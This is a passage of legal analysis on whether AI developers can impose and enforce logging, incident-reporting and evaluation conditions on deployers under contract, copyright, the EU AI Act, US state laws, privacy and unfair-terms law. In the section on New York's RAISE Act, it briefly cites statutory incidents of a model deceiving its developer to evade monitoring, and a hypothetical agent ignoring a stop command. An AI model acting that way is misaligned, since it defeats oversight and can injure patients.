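When Anthropic introduced compulsory retention, the research firm Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) described the rule as overriding existing zero-retention agreements and voiding them for traffic to the new models. This fairly describes the practical effect for a customer that adopted those models, but it is probably too strong as a statement about contract law.

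If a developer has promised not to store prompts, it needs a valid power to change the existing service before it can start storing them for a model the customer already uses. If it instead launches a new model that is available only to customers who let it store their prompts, it is making an offer, and a customer that declines keeps the old model under the original promise.

The launch of Fable 5 looks mostly like a contractual offer. Anthropic made it a Covered Model on the day of its release and did not change customers' arrangements for older models. When a customer with zero data retention turns retention on to use Fable, that is a new act of agreement.

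The contract's wording partly supports the opposite view. The Covered Models clause "supersedes" any modified retention commitment that would otherwise apply, which suggests that some older promises extended to the new models. Anthropic's Service Specific Terms of May 2025 had no such clause. The Commercial Terms define "Services" to include any Anthropic offering that refers to those terms, so a negotiated promise of zero retention for "the Services" could have covered Fable on the day it launched.

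Anthropic would then need either a valid change to the contract or the customer's agreement to the new clause. If it posted the clause on launch day, the update would not have taken effect until July 9 under its 30-day rule. Until then, Anthropic would have had to rely on the customer's decision to switch retention on. A power to update "these Terms" may not apply to a separately signed agreement.

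A lawyer judging a particular deployer's case would want to know:

- whether the zero-retention promise named certain models or covered all present and future services;
- whether both sides signed it as a separate document, and how it could be amended;
- whether the deployer had a right to use new models, for example in return for a commitment to spend a minimum amount;
- who switched retention on, what the screen told them and whether they had authority;
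- whether the older models remained available for the rest of the contract.

Whether the contract entitles the deployer to new models probably matters most. If it does, the deployer could argue that Anthropic had to supply Fable on the old terms. Otherwise, Anthropic could refuse access to Fable, and the deployer would have lost nothing it was owed. Anthropic would have a much weaker case if it applied the rule to a model that a customer was already using with zero retention. This could happen, because Anthropic's support page says designations may change.

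Metz reported in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* in November 2026 that Anthropic was releasing an early version of its promised customer-controlled storage, with customers holding the encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans the data periodically and alerts both sides if it finds a possible problem, but Anthropic cannot read the underlying data. The customer now has to keep the records itself, which comes close to a logging condition. A promise that Anthropic would store nothing does not settle whether the customer has agreed to keep those records.

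### Who can enforce the condition

*Privity*, the rule that only the parties to a contract can enforce it, does not always stop a developer that sells through a cloud company from enforcing its conditions. Under Anthropic's (2024) terms for customers of Google's Vertex AI platform, the customer paid Google but contracted directly with Anthropic. Anthropic could demand information about compliance and require Google to suspend the customer. However, it received data only on how much the customer used the service, not the prompts or outputs, so it had limited evidence to support enforcement.

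A deployer sometimes owes the same duty to two companies. According to ConductAtlas, AWS changed its terms in May 2026 to require users of Claude Platform on AWS to comply with Anthropic's commercial terms and usage policy as well. If a user refused to answer Anthropic's questions, AWS would also have grounds to complain that the user had broken AWS's terms.

If the deployer has a contract only with a reseller, the developer needs third-party rights to enforce its conditions. In California, *Goonewardene v. ADP* (2019) requires the developer to show that it would benefit from the contract, that benefiting it was a motivating purpose of the parties, and that letting it sue fits the contract's aims and the parties' reasonable expectations. In England, the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999 lets an outsider enforce a term if the contract says so, or if the term purports to benefit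 the outsider and the parties did not intend otherwise. The contract must identify the outsider by name, class or description. The developer has a good chance of enforcing a duty to report incidents "to Developer" under either test. However, English commercial contracts often exclude the Act in a standard clause near the end, which would defeat the developer's claim.

If the developer has no rights of its own, it has to persuade the reseller to act, and the reseller may have little reason to sue a paying customer over missing logs. The developer's best option is to rely on its own contract with the reseller, if that contract obliges the reseller to enforce the terms.

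A flow-down clause extends the developer's conditions to the next party in the chain of contracts, but a carelessly drafted one can be hard to apply. Law Insider's *Common use of Anthropic Clause in Contracts* reproduces a clause from three software contracts that binds the buyer to the "most current version" of Anthropic's commercial terms. In those terms, "Customer" means the business that contracts with Anthropic. A court would have to decide whether the software buyer also counts as the "Customer", with its own duty to answer Anthropic's questions. It is also unclear whether "most current" means the version in force when the buyer signs or any version Anthropic posts later. A flow-down clause that states the duty in full and names the developer would avoid both problems.

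### Whether copyright law weakens the condition

Henderson and Lemley (2025) argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that AI companies' terms are weaker than they look, first because a developer may have no copyright in its model's weights or outputs, and so little to license. Training sets the weights largely automatically, without a person choosing each one, and the weights serve a function, which US copyright does not protect. The US Copyright Office also refuses to register purely machine-generated outputs.

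Federal copyright law can displace, or *preempt*, a state-law contract claim that recreates a right Congress chose not to grant. US courts disagree about when this happens. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the federal appeals court in Chicago held that a simple two-party contract is not equivalent to copyright and is therefore enforceable. In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), the federal appeals court in New York held that copyright law preempted a claim that Google had broken a lyrics website's terms by copying its transcriptions. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal trial judge in California rejected X's contract claims over the copying of public posts because X was using a "massive regime of adhesive terms" to create a private copyright system. He distinguished those terms from an arm's-length contract between two sophisticated parties.

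This argument is most damaging to bans on using a model's outputs to train a competitor. Henderson and Lemley think that rules on responsible use are more likely to survive because they concern public safety more than copying, though even those could fail if other courts follow *X Corp.*

A logging or reporting duty on a hosted model is even further from copyright, because it does not stop anyone from copying, adapting or displaying anything. The deployer gets access to a working model on someone else's servers, which is enough to support a promise in return, whoever owns the outputs. Henderson and Lemley themselves accept that a company can generally refuse access, though they warn that this does not justify every condition it might attach. An evaluation right would be vulnerable if the developer used it mainly to catch competitors, because a court might then see it as a way to enforce a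 ban that copyright law had displaced.

Preemption is also a US doctrine. The EU's highest court came close to the opposite view in *Ryanair v PR Aviation* (2015). It held that when neither copyright nor the special database right protected a website's data, EU database law did not stop the website's owner from restricting use of the data by contract.

The argument is stronger against an open-weight licence. A company that downloads the model from the developer and clicks to accept a logging duty has still made a promise. But as Henderson and Lemley point out, people regularly re-upload models with the licence changed or missing, and someone who downloads one of those copies has promised the developer nothing. The developer would need a copyright claim, which can be brought against someone who never agreed to the licence, and it may not have one.

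Two cases show when breaking a licence term also infringes copyright. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a company copied open-source software for model railways without including the credits and notices that its licence required. The licence allowed copying "provided that" users met its terms. A federal appeals court treated those terms as conditions, so copying without meeting them could be infringement. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), World of Warcraft players used a program that played the game for them, which the terms of use forbade. The Ninth Circuit held that the players had broken a promise but had not infringed copyright. Breaking a licence term is infringement only if the forbidden act goes beyond the licence in a way that involves one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights, such as copying.

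*MDY* confirms that a developer that hosts its model would gain little by making logging a condition of the licence. An open-weight developer could try to rely on *Jacobsen* by allowing people to copy the weights "provided that" they keep logs. It would still need a copyright in the weights, and a court might find the link between copying and logging too weak.

### The sample clause

Suppose an engineer at the health-software firm ticked a box on the reseller's order page to accept the developer's terms, and the firm has paid its bills ever since. The firm would struggle to deny that it agreed to those terms, in California or in England. Parts (a) and (b), on logs and incident reports, would very likely be in the contract. Part (c), on evaluation, is more doubtful under English law if it was several links away from the order page, and the firm could cite *Blu-Sky*.

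A negotiated agreement could change the result. If it promises that the firm alone controls access to patients' records, that promise could conflict with part (c), and a clause giving the negotiated agreement priority would probably resolve the conflict in the firm's favour.

The reseller's involvement makes it less certain who can sue. If the box recorded acceptance of a direct contract with the developer, the developer can enforce all three parts. If the firm contracted only with the reseller, the developer has a good argument for third-party rights, because the clause names it as the recipient of the reports and the party entitled to evaluate. An evaluator appointed by the developer has a weaker argument and would probably have to leave enforcement to the developer. The hospitals are bound only if their contracts with the firm bind them. Otherwise, a hospital that did not report a patient's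 injury would not be in breach. The firm would not be in breach either until it became aware of the injury.

Copyright law is unlikely to help the firm, because none of the three parts restricts what the firm may copy or do with the outputs, and it uses a hosted model.

The firm's case would be strongest if the developer had added the clause midway through the contract term. An unannounced change to a web page would probably not bind the firm. If the developer gave 30 days' notice under a valid change clause, it could defend parts (a) and (b) as extensions of existing duties to cooperate on safety, if the contract had any. Part (c) would be vulnerable under *Badie*. The developer could avoid most of that argument by showing the new clause to an authorised administrator and requiring them to click to accept it before the firm next used the model.

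## Whether legislation requires, supports or forbids the condition

Legislation can affect a contractual condition in three ways. A statute may impose the same duty on the deployer directly, so that the deployer has to perform it even if the contract fails. It may impose a duty on the developer that is hard to fulfil without the deployer's help, which gives the developer a good reason for the condition, but the statute itself does not bind the deployer. Or it may forbid what the condition requires. Okoro and Radeljić (2026) point out in *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* that a company does not become subject to a statute by accepting a clause modelled on it.

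### Who reports to whom under the EU AI Act

The AI Act and access contracts use the term "deployer" differently. Under the Act, the developer of a model such as Claude is the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, a company that sells an AI *system* under its own name is the provider of that system, and the organisation that uses the system is the "deployer". The sample firm is therefore a deployer under its contract with the developer but a provider under the Act, and the hospital that buys its software is the deployer under the Act. The Act requires the hospital to report to the firm and the firm to report to the authorities, but it does not require the firm to report to the model's developer.

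Most of these duties apply only to high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment, credit scoring or emergency triage. Others are high-risk because they are products, or safety components of products, that need outside certification under EU safety law, as many medical devices do. The sample firm's record-summary system could fall into the second group if the firm intends clinicians to rely on the summaries for diagnosis or treatment.

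| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires | Deadline or period | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25(4) | Supplier of the model and provider of the high-risk system | Written agreement on information, access and assistance | None stated | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 26(5) | User of the high-risk system | Monitor it; report serious incidents to the system's provider, then to others including the authorities | "Immediately" | December 2027 or August 2028 |
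| 26(6) | User of the high-risk system | Keep the logs it controls | At least six months | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 55(1)(c) | Developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Track, document and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay" | August 2025 |
| 72 | Provider of the high-risk system | Collect and analyse data on its performance | Throughout its lifetime | August 2026 on paper, later in practice |
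| 73 | Provider of the high-risk system | Report serious incidents to national authorities | 2, 10 or 15 days | August 2026 on paper, later in practice |

The official text on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* page requires the user of a high-risk system to monitor it according to its instructions. If the user has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, the user must stop using it and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer within another 24 hours, the user takes over the provider's reporting duties.

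An employer that bought a finished recruitment system from a developer would be a deployer in both senses. Article 26 would then overlap with parts (a) and (b) of the sample clause but set stricter requirements, so the employer could comply with its contract and still break the law. It would have to keep logs for six months instead of 30 days, and report incidents within 24 hours instead of 72.

Article 72 requires the system's provider to collect data that "may be provided by deployers", as reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72* page. "May" leaves the provider free to use other sources, but the deadlines in Article 73 make it risky to do without customers' reports. The provider has 15 days to report most serious incidents, 10 days for a death, and 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement" affecting people in several countries,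 though it can send an incomplete report first. The time runs from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. If it can run from when the hospital becomes aware, a firm that hears about an injury on day 14 has one day left to report it. The Commission's draft mostly counts from the provider's own awareness, but refers to both at one point. Either way, the firm has a strong reason to put a reporting clause in its contracts with hospitals, but the developer cannot use Article 73 to justify its own clause against the firm.

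The draft guidance may still help to interpret that clause, because the sample definition copies the Act's phrase "directly or indirectly leads to" and a court might look at how the Commission understands it. According to the draft, serious harm to health includes a condition that requires hospital treatment. One of its examples of indirect harm is a system that wrongly classifies a patient as low-risk, so that a doctor misses an illness. The omitted allergy that put a patient in intensive care would meet this standard, but harm caused by a user's wrong and unexpected use of the system would not.

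Under Article 73(10) of the AI Act, providers of medical devices report only infringements of fundamental rights, because the EU's Medical Device Regulation already covers injuries. If the firm's product is a medical device, the patient's injury is therefore reported to the authorities under that regulation.

### What the developer owes the deployer, and when

Article 25(4) requires a model's developer and a business that builds a high-risk system on the model to agree in writing on the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the business needs to comply with the Act. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) expressly added AI models to the products covered and made violations punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies. Developers that publish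 general-purpose models under open-source licences are not exempt from Article 25(4).

The article requires the developer to help the deployer, not the reverse. A developer could reasonably argue that it needs to see some logs to help investigate a failure, but that argument justifies a narrow request after an incident much better than two evaluations a year. In negotiations, the firm can argue that a contract giving the developer evaluation rights but giving the firm no technical information could expose the developer to a fine.

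Neither side can rely on Article 25(4) yet. The 2026 Regulation, published in the Official Journal on July 24, postponed Articles 25 and 26 until December 2, 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and August 2, 2028 for products under safety law. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product law gives enough protection for some of these duties to be limited, which could reduce what Article 25 requires for medical devices.

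Article 73 almost certainly does not yet require incident reporting for a system on sale today. The amendments left the chapter containing Articles 72 and 73 at the general start date of August 2, 2026, but postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. The Act also applies to high-risk systems already on the market when those rules start only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

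If the sample firm launches its product before August 2028, the high-risk rules will not apply to it until the firm makes a significant design change, which could be years later. Replacing the underlying model might well count as such a change. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals, must comply by August 2, 2030 even if their design does not change.

### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

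Article 55 already requires developers of general-purpose models with *systemic risk* to keep track of serious incidents and report relevant information to the AI Office. The postponement did not affect this duty. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Its Commitment 9 replaces "without undue delay" with specific deadlines for a first report. Signatories have 2 days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model's weights, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. They also undertake to help downstream companies and users report incidents by telling them about any direct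 reporting channels.

Article 55 gives the developer a better reason for part (b) than any other legislation discussed here, since a developer can't track harm that it never hears about. But Article 55 does not oblige the developer to make reporting compulsory. A well-publicised voluntary channel might be enough, and six of the 11 developers in Sidhu and colleagues' survey had one. Article 55 gives less support to part (a), because 30 days of routine logs mostly record requests that harmed nobody.

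### California, New York and the federal government

Two US states have passed laws requiring developers to report incidents. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the original act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026. Both statutes bind companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A business that only sends prompts to such a model has no reporting duty under either.

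The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, defines a "critical safety incident" as any of four events, which closely match California's:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds;
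- the developer or user loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

A developer can detect the first and last of these events on its own systems. The other two could happen inside a deployer's product. The third event requires only one injured person. If a hospital's AI agent ignored a command to stop and gave a patient the wrong dose, that might qualify, though the act does not define loss of control. The missing allergy would not qualify, because the software made an ordinary mistake.

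Neither statute requires a developer to obtain reports from deployers. California gives a developer 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. New York gives it 72 hours after it determines, or learns enough facts to reasonably believe, that an incident has occurred. Both set a 24-hour deadline for imminent risks. The statutes may slightly discourage developers from asking deployers for reports, because learning of an incident exposes a developer to these deadlines and to possible penalties. New York's penalties are up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

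The rules on safety frameworks have the opposite effect. Both states require large developers to publish a framework explaining how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and can penalise them for not following it. If that framework describes compulsory reporting by deployers, the developer has a legal reason to enforce part (b). New York's new AI office can also add reporting requirements by regulation, including for information gathered after an incident.

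If a deployer uses all of its 72 hours under the sample clause and the developer then uses all of its 72 hours under the RAISE Act, the New York office receives the report six days after the deployer learned of the incident. This is lawful because the developer's 72 hours start only when the developer itself learns the facts. Members of the public can also report to the office, so a deployer worried about the delay could report the incident there directly.

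No federal measure appears to have displaced either statute. DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes an executive order of December 11, 2025 that tells federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome. The order cannot override a state law by itself. That would take an act of Congress or a court ruling that the state law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) still described state reporting duties as current in October 2026 and found that Congress had created no federal system for stopping dangerous AI. Both states would let developers comply with an equivalent federal reporting rule instead, once the state has designated it. A successful federal challenge would remove the developer's duty to the state but not the deployer's contractual promise to the developer.

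### Void, excused or caught between two duties

If a law forbids what a condition demands and the deployer never had a lawful way to perform it, the condition is void. Germany's Federal Court of Justice reached this result in 1991 in a case about a doctor who had transferred unpaid bills to a billing company without his patients' consent. The transfer was void because it required him to reveal their secrets, which is a crime.

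A court will often excuse performance if the law changes after the parties sign. In *Ralli Bros* (1920), Spain capped freight charges after the parties had agreed a higher rate, payable in Barcelona. The English Court of Appeal held that the charterers did not have to pay the excess. California's Civil Code also excuses performance to the extent that the "operation of law" prevents it, even if the contract says otherwise.

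The third position is the worst for the deployer. The deployer has promised something that would be lawful only with someone's permission, without getting that permission, and must now break either the law or the contract. In *Peter Cassidy Seed* (1957), a Finnish company sold ants' eggs for export but could not get a licence. An English court ordered it to pay damages because it had taken on the risk of not getting one.

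Most conflicts over access conditions are of this third kind, because privacy and secrecy laws usually allow disclosure with the right permission. Courts also try to avoid finding a conflict. Under California's Civil Code, they must read a contract as lawful if its wording and the parties' intention allow, and enforce its lawful parts even if other parts are unlawful. English courts take a similar approach. A deployer that successfully pleads illegality avoids liability for breach, but the developer is not normally obliged to keep supplying the model.

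### Patients' data

Under the GDPR, the hospital is normally the *controller*, which decides why and how to use patients' data. The firm is its *processor* and may handle the data only on the hospital's documented instructions, so it cannot agree to show patients' records to a developer without the hospital's approval. Without that approval, the firm violates the GDPR if it performs the condition and breaches its contract with the developer if it refuses. The GDPR does not make the condition void, and a firm that knew the rules when it signed is unlikely to be excused from performing it.

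Unlike a contractual duty, a statutory duty to keep logs would make it easier to justify storing the personal data in them. Under the GDPR, a legal obligation is a ground for using personal data only if EU or member state law imposes it, so neither the sample clause nor a California statute qualifies. Once Article 26(6) of the AI Act applies, a hospital can cite it to justify keeping logs for six months, although health data need a further justification. Data protection law takes precedence over Article 26(6), and the 2026 amendments did not change that.

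*Data minimisation*, the rule that an organisation may use only the personal data it needs for its purpose, affects what the logs contain more than whether they exist. Part (a) requires "logs of its use" without specifying their content, so the firm could record times, model versions and errors, and replace the patient's text with a reference number. Such logs would probably satisfy both the clause and the GDPR, but they would omit the prompts and outputs, which are among the first things Ezell and colleagues say an investigator needs.

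Part (c) is a bigger problem, because an evaluator who examines the live system may see patients' records. Germany's Criminal Code makes it a crime for doctors and the people who assist them to reveal patients' secrets. Its exception for outside companies whose services the hospital uses should cover the firm, but is harder to apply to an evaluator who reads records for the developer's own safety work. If part (c) could only mean access to live records, German law might make it void, as it did with the doctor's bills. Since the clause doesn't specify live records, the firm can offer the evaluator a copy of the system filled with invented patients, though the developer would learn less from that than from real use.

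In the United States, the federal privacy rules known as HIPAA similarly let the firm disclose patients' information only as its contract with the hospital or the law allows. This restriction would not apply if the firm removed everything that identifies the patient, but HIPAA's standard list of identifiers includes dates of treatment, which an incident report can hardly leave out. The firm would therefore need the hospital's permission, or an expert's finding that the risk of identification is very small.

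A developer that monitors conversations may also face claims under California's wiretapping law. In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), callers to several companies' customer service lines sued over an AI service that Google supplied. A federal trial judge let the case proceed because Google was allegedly capable of using the conversations for its own purposes, which could make it an eavesdropper under the law. Patients who chat with a hospital's assistant might make a similar claim against a developer that stores their messages to look for misuse. Their consent would defeat the claim, so again the deployer has to get permission before it accepts the condition. Keeping the logs in storage the deployer controls would reduce the conflict, but the deployer would still need to tell patients.

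### Banks, lawyers and employers

Customers can waive some of a bank's duties of secrecy but not others. Under *Tournier* (1924), an English bank must keep customers' affairs confidential unless they consent to disclosure. A bank that agrees to let a developer review customers' data without their consent has taken on conflicting duties to the developer and to its customers. US law forbids a bank to reveal that it has filed a suspicious activity report with the government, even if the customer consents. If the bank could answer a developer's question only by revealing such a report, it would have to refuse, and a court would not enforce the developer's condition to that extent.

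Outsourcing rules can also require contracts to let deployers audit developers. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a financial company's contract for technology that supports critical or important functions must give the company and its regulators rights of access, inspection and audit over the supplier. This doesn't void the developer's right to evaluate the company's system. But a company that accepts a developer's standard terms without those audit rights may violate DORA even if it meets all of the developer's conditions.

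Lawyers will often want to delay an incident report until they have investigated. Legal privilege does not justify the delay, because it protects communications with lawyers but not the underlying facts (*Upjohn*, US Supreme Court, 1981), and a report can satisfy part (b) with facts alone. The main risk is that the report later helps someone who sues the firm. In *Waugh* (1980), the British Railways Board had written a report on a fatal accident partly for safety and partly for its lawyers. The House of Lords ordered the Board to give the report to the victim's widow because litigation was not its dominant purpose. A report that a contract requires within 72 hours is even harder to present as preparation for a lawsuit. The firm should therefore leave its lawyers' analysis out of the report, especially since the developer might be its opponent in a dispute over who pays.

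Monitoring poses a harder problem for a law firm that uses a model, because the firm's prompts may be privileged. The privilege belongs to the firm's clients, so the firm should not accept human review of those prompts without the clients' consent.

Employment law can affect logging, because logs show how staff work. In Germany, works councils, which represent employees, have a say when an employer introduces technology that can monitor staff. In 2024 the Hamburg labour court refused to stop a company from letting employees use ChatGPT through private accounts, partly because the employer had no access to records of their use. A logging condition would remove that argument. The condition would remain valid between developer and deployer, but a German company that accepted it before reaching agreement with its works council might have to choose between breaching the contract and facing an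 injunction. The AI Act will also require employers to inform workers before using a high-risk system at work.

### One incident, hour by hour

Suppose a German hospital admits the patient with the allergy to intensive care at 8 a.m. on a Monday in December 2026. The firm's product is a medical device, the model is one with systemic risk, and the model's developer has signed the Code of Practice.

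| Time | Event | Sample clause | Legislation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, 8 a.m. | The patient enters intensive care | No duty yet, because the firm does not know | No reporting deadline for the firm yet |
| Monday, 2 p.m. | The hospital phones the firm | The 72 hours for part (b) begin | The firm's 10 days under the Medical Device Regulation begin |
| Tuesday | An engineer wants to fix the software | The firm must keep Monday's logs | The firm must inform the authority before any change that could affect the investigation |
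| Thursday, 2 p.m. | The firm reports to the developer without naming the patient | Deadline for part (b) | The developer's 15 days under the Code begin, if it sees a likely link to the model |
| Day 10 (Thursday) | The firm reports to the German authority | No further duty | Deadline under the Medical Device Regulation |
| Day 18 (Friday) | The developer reports to the AI Office | No duty for the firm | Deadline under the Code |
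| Day 20 (Sunday) | The developer asks to evaluate the product | Part (c) allows it | Secrecy law and the GDPR restrict access to live records |
| Day 30 (Wednesday) | Monday's logs reach the end of the contractual period | The firm may delete them | The firm should keep those relevant to the investigation or a lawsuit, and delete personal data it no longer needs |

The 10-day deadline applies to death or an unanticipated serious deterioration in health, and Great Britain has the same limit for medical devices. In the United States, if the product counts as a medical device, the manufacturer has 30 days to tell the Food and Drug Administration. SB 53 and the RAISE Act would not apply to this injury in any of the three places. The GDPR's own 72-hour rule would not apply either, because it concerns breaches of data security, and the patient's original record is intact and no outsider has seen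 it.

The developer's deadline falls a week before the German authority's, so the firm will probably have to report before it knows whether the model or its own code dropped the allergy. Not knowing the cause does not excuse a late report, because part (b) depends on when the firm becomes aware of the incident. But the clause covers only events in which "use of the Model" led to the harm, so if the fault lay entirely in the firm's own code, the firm could argue that it never had to report. Waiting to find out would be unwise, since the summary came from the model and a court could easily find an indirect link between the model and the harm.

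## Whether unfair-terms law strikes the condition out

A court can strike out a condition as unfair even if it is part of the contract and complies with privacy law. Under a 1993 EU directive, a standard term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance between the parties. The UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015 has much the same test, but neither law's test protects businesses.

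Legislators tend to assume that a business can read a contract, pay for advice, insure itself and buy elsewhere, and that trade suffers if courts undo deals. The first assumption fits a bank better than the sample firm, which has 60 employees and accepted terms that the developer does not negotiate. Several legislatures have therefore given businesses some protection too, but it usually covers fewer terms than consumer protection does or requires more extreme unfairness.

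### Article 13 of the EU Data Act

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/2854*, known as the Data Act, mostly concerns data from connected products such as cars and farm machinery, but Article 13 covers unfair terms about data in contracts between businesses generally. It protects any enterprise, not only the small and medium-sized ones covered by the Commission's 2022 proposal. An enterprise is anyone acting for the purposes of a trade, business or profession, so a private hospital chain qualifies, but a ministry that uses a model for its public duties probably doesn't.

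A developer outside the EU may fall under the Act, which applies to providers of "data processing services" wherever they are established if their customers are in the EU. Gauci, in *The EU Data Act and Generative AI*, argues that metered access to a model fits this category because the business customer is in substance buying computing power, and that platforms such as Amazon Bedrock fit it even more clearly. The contract's choice of law could be a bigger obstacle. Anthropic's European customers contract under Irish law, which includes the Data Act. If a German firm accepts Californian law instead, it is unsettled whether Article 13 overrides that choice. Article 13 bars the parties from excluding it but does not mention contracts governed by non-EU law.

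Article 13 protects a business only against a term that the other side has "unilaterally imposed", meaning that the other side supplied the term and the business could not influence its content "despite an attempt to negotiate it". According to the Act's recitals, a term that one side provides and the other simply accepts is not imposed. An engineer who clicks through an order page therefore gets no protection from Article 13, however harsh the terms.

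*Unfair contractual terms*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, treats a request to change the term as an attempt to negotiate, whether or not there was any real willingness to negotiate. An email asking the developer to delete part (c) of the sample clause should be enough, even if the only response is an automatic reply. The developer has the burden of proving that it did not impose the term. It could do so by showing that nobody asked for a change, so the firm should keep a copy of the email.

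This requirement fits badly with the Act's stated aim of protecting businesses that have to accept take-it-or-leave-it terms, because those businesses have the least reason to try negotiating. A court might be lenient with a firm that ordered through a page with no way to object, but the wording leaves little room for that.

A term is unfair if using it "grossly deviates from good commercial practice" on data and breaches the duty to deal fairly and in good faith. Under the recitals, this covers only excessive terms where a stronger party has abused its position, and the vast majority of one-sided business terms remain valid. A term that reflects mandatory EU law cannot be unfair. This exception would protect a clause that repeated a hospital's six-month logging duty under Article 26 of the AI Act, once that duty applies. It would not protect part (b), because Article 55 requires the developer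 to track incidents but does not require deployers to report them.

The Act also lists terms that are always unfair and terms that are presumed unfair unless the party that imposed them proves otherwise. The examples here are invented.

| Status | What the term does | How it might appear in an access contract |
|---|---|---|
| Always unfair | Excludes or limits the imposing party's liability for intentional acts or gross negligence | A cap on damages that covers even a grossly negligent leak of stored prompts |
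| Always unfair | Excludes the other party's remedies, or the imposing party's liability for breach | No claim if the developer keeps prompts longer than it promised |
| Always unfair | Gives the imposing party the exclusive right to interpret a term or judge whether data conform to the contract | The developer alone decides what counts as a "Serious Incident" |
| Presumed unfair | Inappropriately limits remedies or liability, or extends the other party's liability | The deployer pays for every loss after a late report, whatever caused it |
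| Presumed unfair | Allows access to and use of the other party's data in a way that is significantly detrimental to its legitimate interests | The developer's product team studies a competitor's prompts |
| Presumed unfair | Stops the other party from using its own data adequately | The deployer may not use its logs to compare models |
| Presumed unfair | Stops the other party from ending the contract within a reasonable period | The deployer must share logs for five years with no way out |
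| Presumed unfair | Stops the other party from getting a copy of its data | The developer stores the prompts but refuses to supply them after an accident |
| Presumed unfair | Allows termination at unreasonably short notice without serious grounds | The developer ends the contract overnight because one log is missing |
| Presumed unfair | Allows substantial changes to the price or to the data to be shared, without a valid reason and a right to leave | The developer extends logging from 30 days to a year without explanation |

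The last row applies to conditions that a developer adds later. In a contract with no fixed end, a change clause avoids the presumption if it specifies a valid reason for changes, requires reasonable notice, and lets the deployer end the contract at no cost. A clause that only allows the developer to post new terms with 30 days' notice would not meet the first requirement because it gives no reason.

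An unfair term does not bind the business it was imposed on, and the rest of the contract stands if it makes sense without the term. Bundesnetzagentur adds that the whole term generally falls, because a court cannot normally keep the acceptable part. Deployers may find this most useful against limits on liability. If the developer's cap of 12 months' fees made no exception for gross negligence, and the deployer had tried to negotiate it, the cap could stop applying to all claims about data. After a leak of patients' records, removing the cap could be worth far more to the deployer than escaping a duty to keep logs.

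Article 13 applies to contracts concluded after September 12, 2025. From September 12, 2027, it will also apply to older contracts that run indefinitely or end on or after January 11, 2034. A three-year contract signed in August 2025 will therefore never be covered. A deployer that accepted open-ended terms in March 2025 cannot rely on Article 13 until September 12, 2027, unless it made a new agreement in the meantime. Switching on data retention in 2026 to use one of Anthropic's covered models might count as a new agreement, at least for the retention clause.

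The Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law that the Commission proposed in November 2025, would rewrite much of the Data Act but apparently not Article 13. BILL's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*, an AI-generated legislative tracker, does not include Article 13 in its list of articles that the package would change. Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act*, which summarises the Council's draft, does not mention it either. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' agreed position on October 21, 2026. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported a day later that negotiations on a final text were still to come, so an amendment remains possible. No court appears to have published a decision applying Article 13 to an AI contract. By September 2028,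 the Commission must review whether the lists of unfair terms are up to date.

### Whether Article 13 reaches prompts and logs

The deployer's case starts with the Act's definition of data as any digital representation of acts, facts or information, which plainly covers prompts and logs. The chapter containing Article 13 applies to "any private sector data" that one enterprise accesses and uses under a contract with another, even if the contract is mainly about something else. The European Commission's *FAQ Data Act versione 1.4 22 gennaio 2026* (2026) gives cloud computing contracts as an example. It also mentions terms on how a party accesses data, what it may use them for and how it protects them, and a retention clause deals with all three.

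A court would probably treat a clause that lets a developer store and read prompts as a term on data access and use. The developer could respond that the same FAQ excludes terms on the "characteristics or technicalities" of a cloud service. It could describe retention as a security feature, like a firewall, and argue that the deployer sends prompts to get answers rather than to make data available. For outputs, it could also cite a recital that puts information derived through "proprietary, complex algorithms" outside the Act, and Gauci concludes that the Act offers no route to model outputs as such. But that recital concerns data from connected products, and Article 13's own wording covers any private sector data.

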